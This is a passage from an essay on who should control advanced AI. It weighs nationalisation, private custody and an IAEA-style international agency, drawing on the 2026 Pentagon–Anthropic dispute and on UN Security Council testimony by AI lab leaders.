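A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. It could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. It could publish what its systems can do and how risky they are, and stay somewhat independent of the government. Its charter could forbid it from lobbying, buying political advertising or investing in the media. But somebody would have to enforce these rules against an organisation with much better AI than anyone else, and Forethought had seen no plan that seemed strong enough.

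MacAskill's later proposal addresses part of this criticism by having several governments hold switches and pieces of the model. It does not restore the independent experts or the competition, so it depends heavily on the smaller founding countries' willingness to confront the United States.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the American government challenged a company's power to limit how the military used its AI. The armed forces were using Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, or to declare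 it a risk to the military's supply chain.

Anthropic did not give way, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would treat the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures.

The Pentagon had a reasonable argument, since voters elect the government, not Anthropic's directors, to make military policy. But the company's refusal made the disagreement public and brought it before a court. If the government had owned Claude, officials could have settled the matter privately, although employees might have resigned.

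The veto was also limited because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Within hours, OpenAI made its own agreement for classified work, with what it described as similar restrictions. If three companies each had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing a request, the government would still have an 87.5 per cent chance of finding one that agreed. Bostrom's second veto is therefore strongest when there is only one company, which is also when that company has the most power.

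Soon afterwards, Altman wrote in a public question-and-answer session that he had long thought it might be better if AGI were built as a government project. He did not think this was likely on the current path.

### Should the government take over?

Calls for nationalisation grew more common as 2026 went on. In May the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Italy's populist Five Star Movement included state-run AI in its programme. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objected that the party had confused state ownership of AI with keeping Italian data under Italian control, which private companies could also do.

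Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said that AI companies faced unlimited liability and might end up asking the government to take them over, according to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*. He was guessing at his competitors' motives, but they do have an incentive to ask, because a state takeover could move the cost of a disaster from shareholders to taxpayers. Under the jointly owned insurer that Trout proposes, shareholders would still stand to lose money.

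Opponents of nationalisation mostly want the government to regulate or stay out of the way. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) thinks the state would do better as a referee than as the main player, and should provide controlled settings for testing new tools. Adam Thierer points out in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution has produced calls for political control. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in September that he hoped the government would not take stakes in AI companies (BOL News, *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*). He also opposed stronger regulation in advance, preferring to enforce existing laws after something goes wrong.

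Khanna's argument fits the nuclear record better than Michael's does. A government that ran the AI industry would have to regulate itself, which the Energy Department did badly at its weapons plants. But enforcing the law after harm occurs works only if the damage is small enough to repair.

Nationalisation would also be expensive. The American constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic alone was seeking a valuation of $1 trillion or more before its listing. Partial control costs less. The Trump administration has taken 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the government veto certain decisions. Such soft nationalisation would resemble Bostrom's two vetoes if the company could still refuse the government's requests. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick mocks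 Republicans for supporting such stakes after years of calling their opponents socialists.

### An international agency

In October 2026 Altman told his staff about three ways to govern superintelligence, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story, gives more detail. He preferred an international agency like the IAEA, which would inspect developers once their models passed a certain level of capability. In the second route, the leading laboratories would merge. He rejected the third, in which one company gets so far ahead that it can stop all the others. But he told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while everyone waited for an agreement.

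An agency of this kind would inspect the companies, which would remain the custodians. Copying a model leaves nothing missing for inspectors to detect, so the agency would probably have to monitor large data centres and the supply of chips.

Some of the same people had taken their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman told the council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Amodei asked governments to begin with narrow agreements: a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, ways to verify one another's promises, common tests for dangerous models and notice of serious incidents (Zee News, *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*).

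Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, went further and called for licences for frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also told the council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, saying the race resulted from their own choices (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

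France wanted an international framework, and China called for stronger regulation and cooperation in emergencies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The United States opposed a global regulator. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But his government was talking with China about a way for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents, and it announced one two days later.

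Amodei's proposals would be easier to agree on than a joint laboratory, because each country could keep its own AI industry. But Lilienthal's board rejected inspection in 1946 because it too would have let each country keep its own atomic industry.

### What the two sides believe about the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give people outside the United States, but much of it depends on facts that nobody knows yet.

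The choice depends most on how far ahead the first AGI would put its owner. If American developers remain only a few months apart, several companies can restrain one another, and merging them would remove that protection. If AGI can improve itself so fast that nobody catches up, competition will end with a single winner anyway, and governments would do better to decide beforehand who should control the AGI. AI already does a growing share of AI research, but this does not show whether a small lead would become permanent.

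People also disagree about how China would respond. Bostrom thinks owning shares in an American company might make rivals a little less eager to race, while MacAskill hopes to persuade them with access and a share of the profits. Forethought predicted in a 2024 analysis that merging Western projects would intensify the race. A Chinese government that feared American control of AGI might not accept shares that an American court or president could take away. In 1946 the Soviet Union turned down an offer of partnership from the United States, which was ahead in atomic technology.

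Bostrom expects governments to respect property, while MacAskill expects a powerful member to respect a treaty. The US government's dispute with Anthropic gives both some cause for concern, because the government tried to punish the company for using its right to refuse. A court intervened quickly, which supports Bostrom's expectation, but no court could easily enforce a treaty against the United States.

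How soon AGI arrives may determine who builds it before there is enough evidence to choose between the options. Intelsat took two years to get from an American law to a signed agreement, even with a willing leader and no serious rival. The IAEA's uranium reserve took nine years from approval to delivery. If AGI is only a year or two away, companies will almost certainly build it, under whatever rules exist by then. MacAskill therefore recommends drafting the details of an international project now, in case a crisis suddenly makes governments willing to sign.
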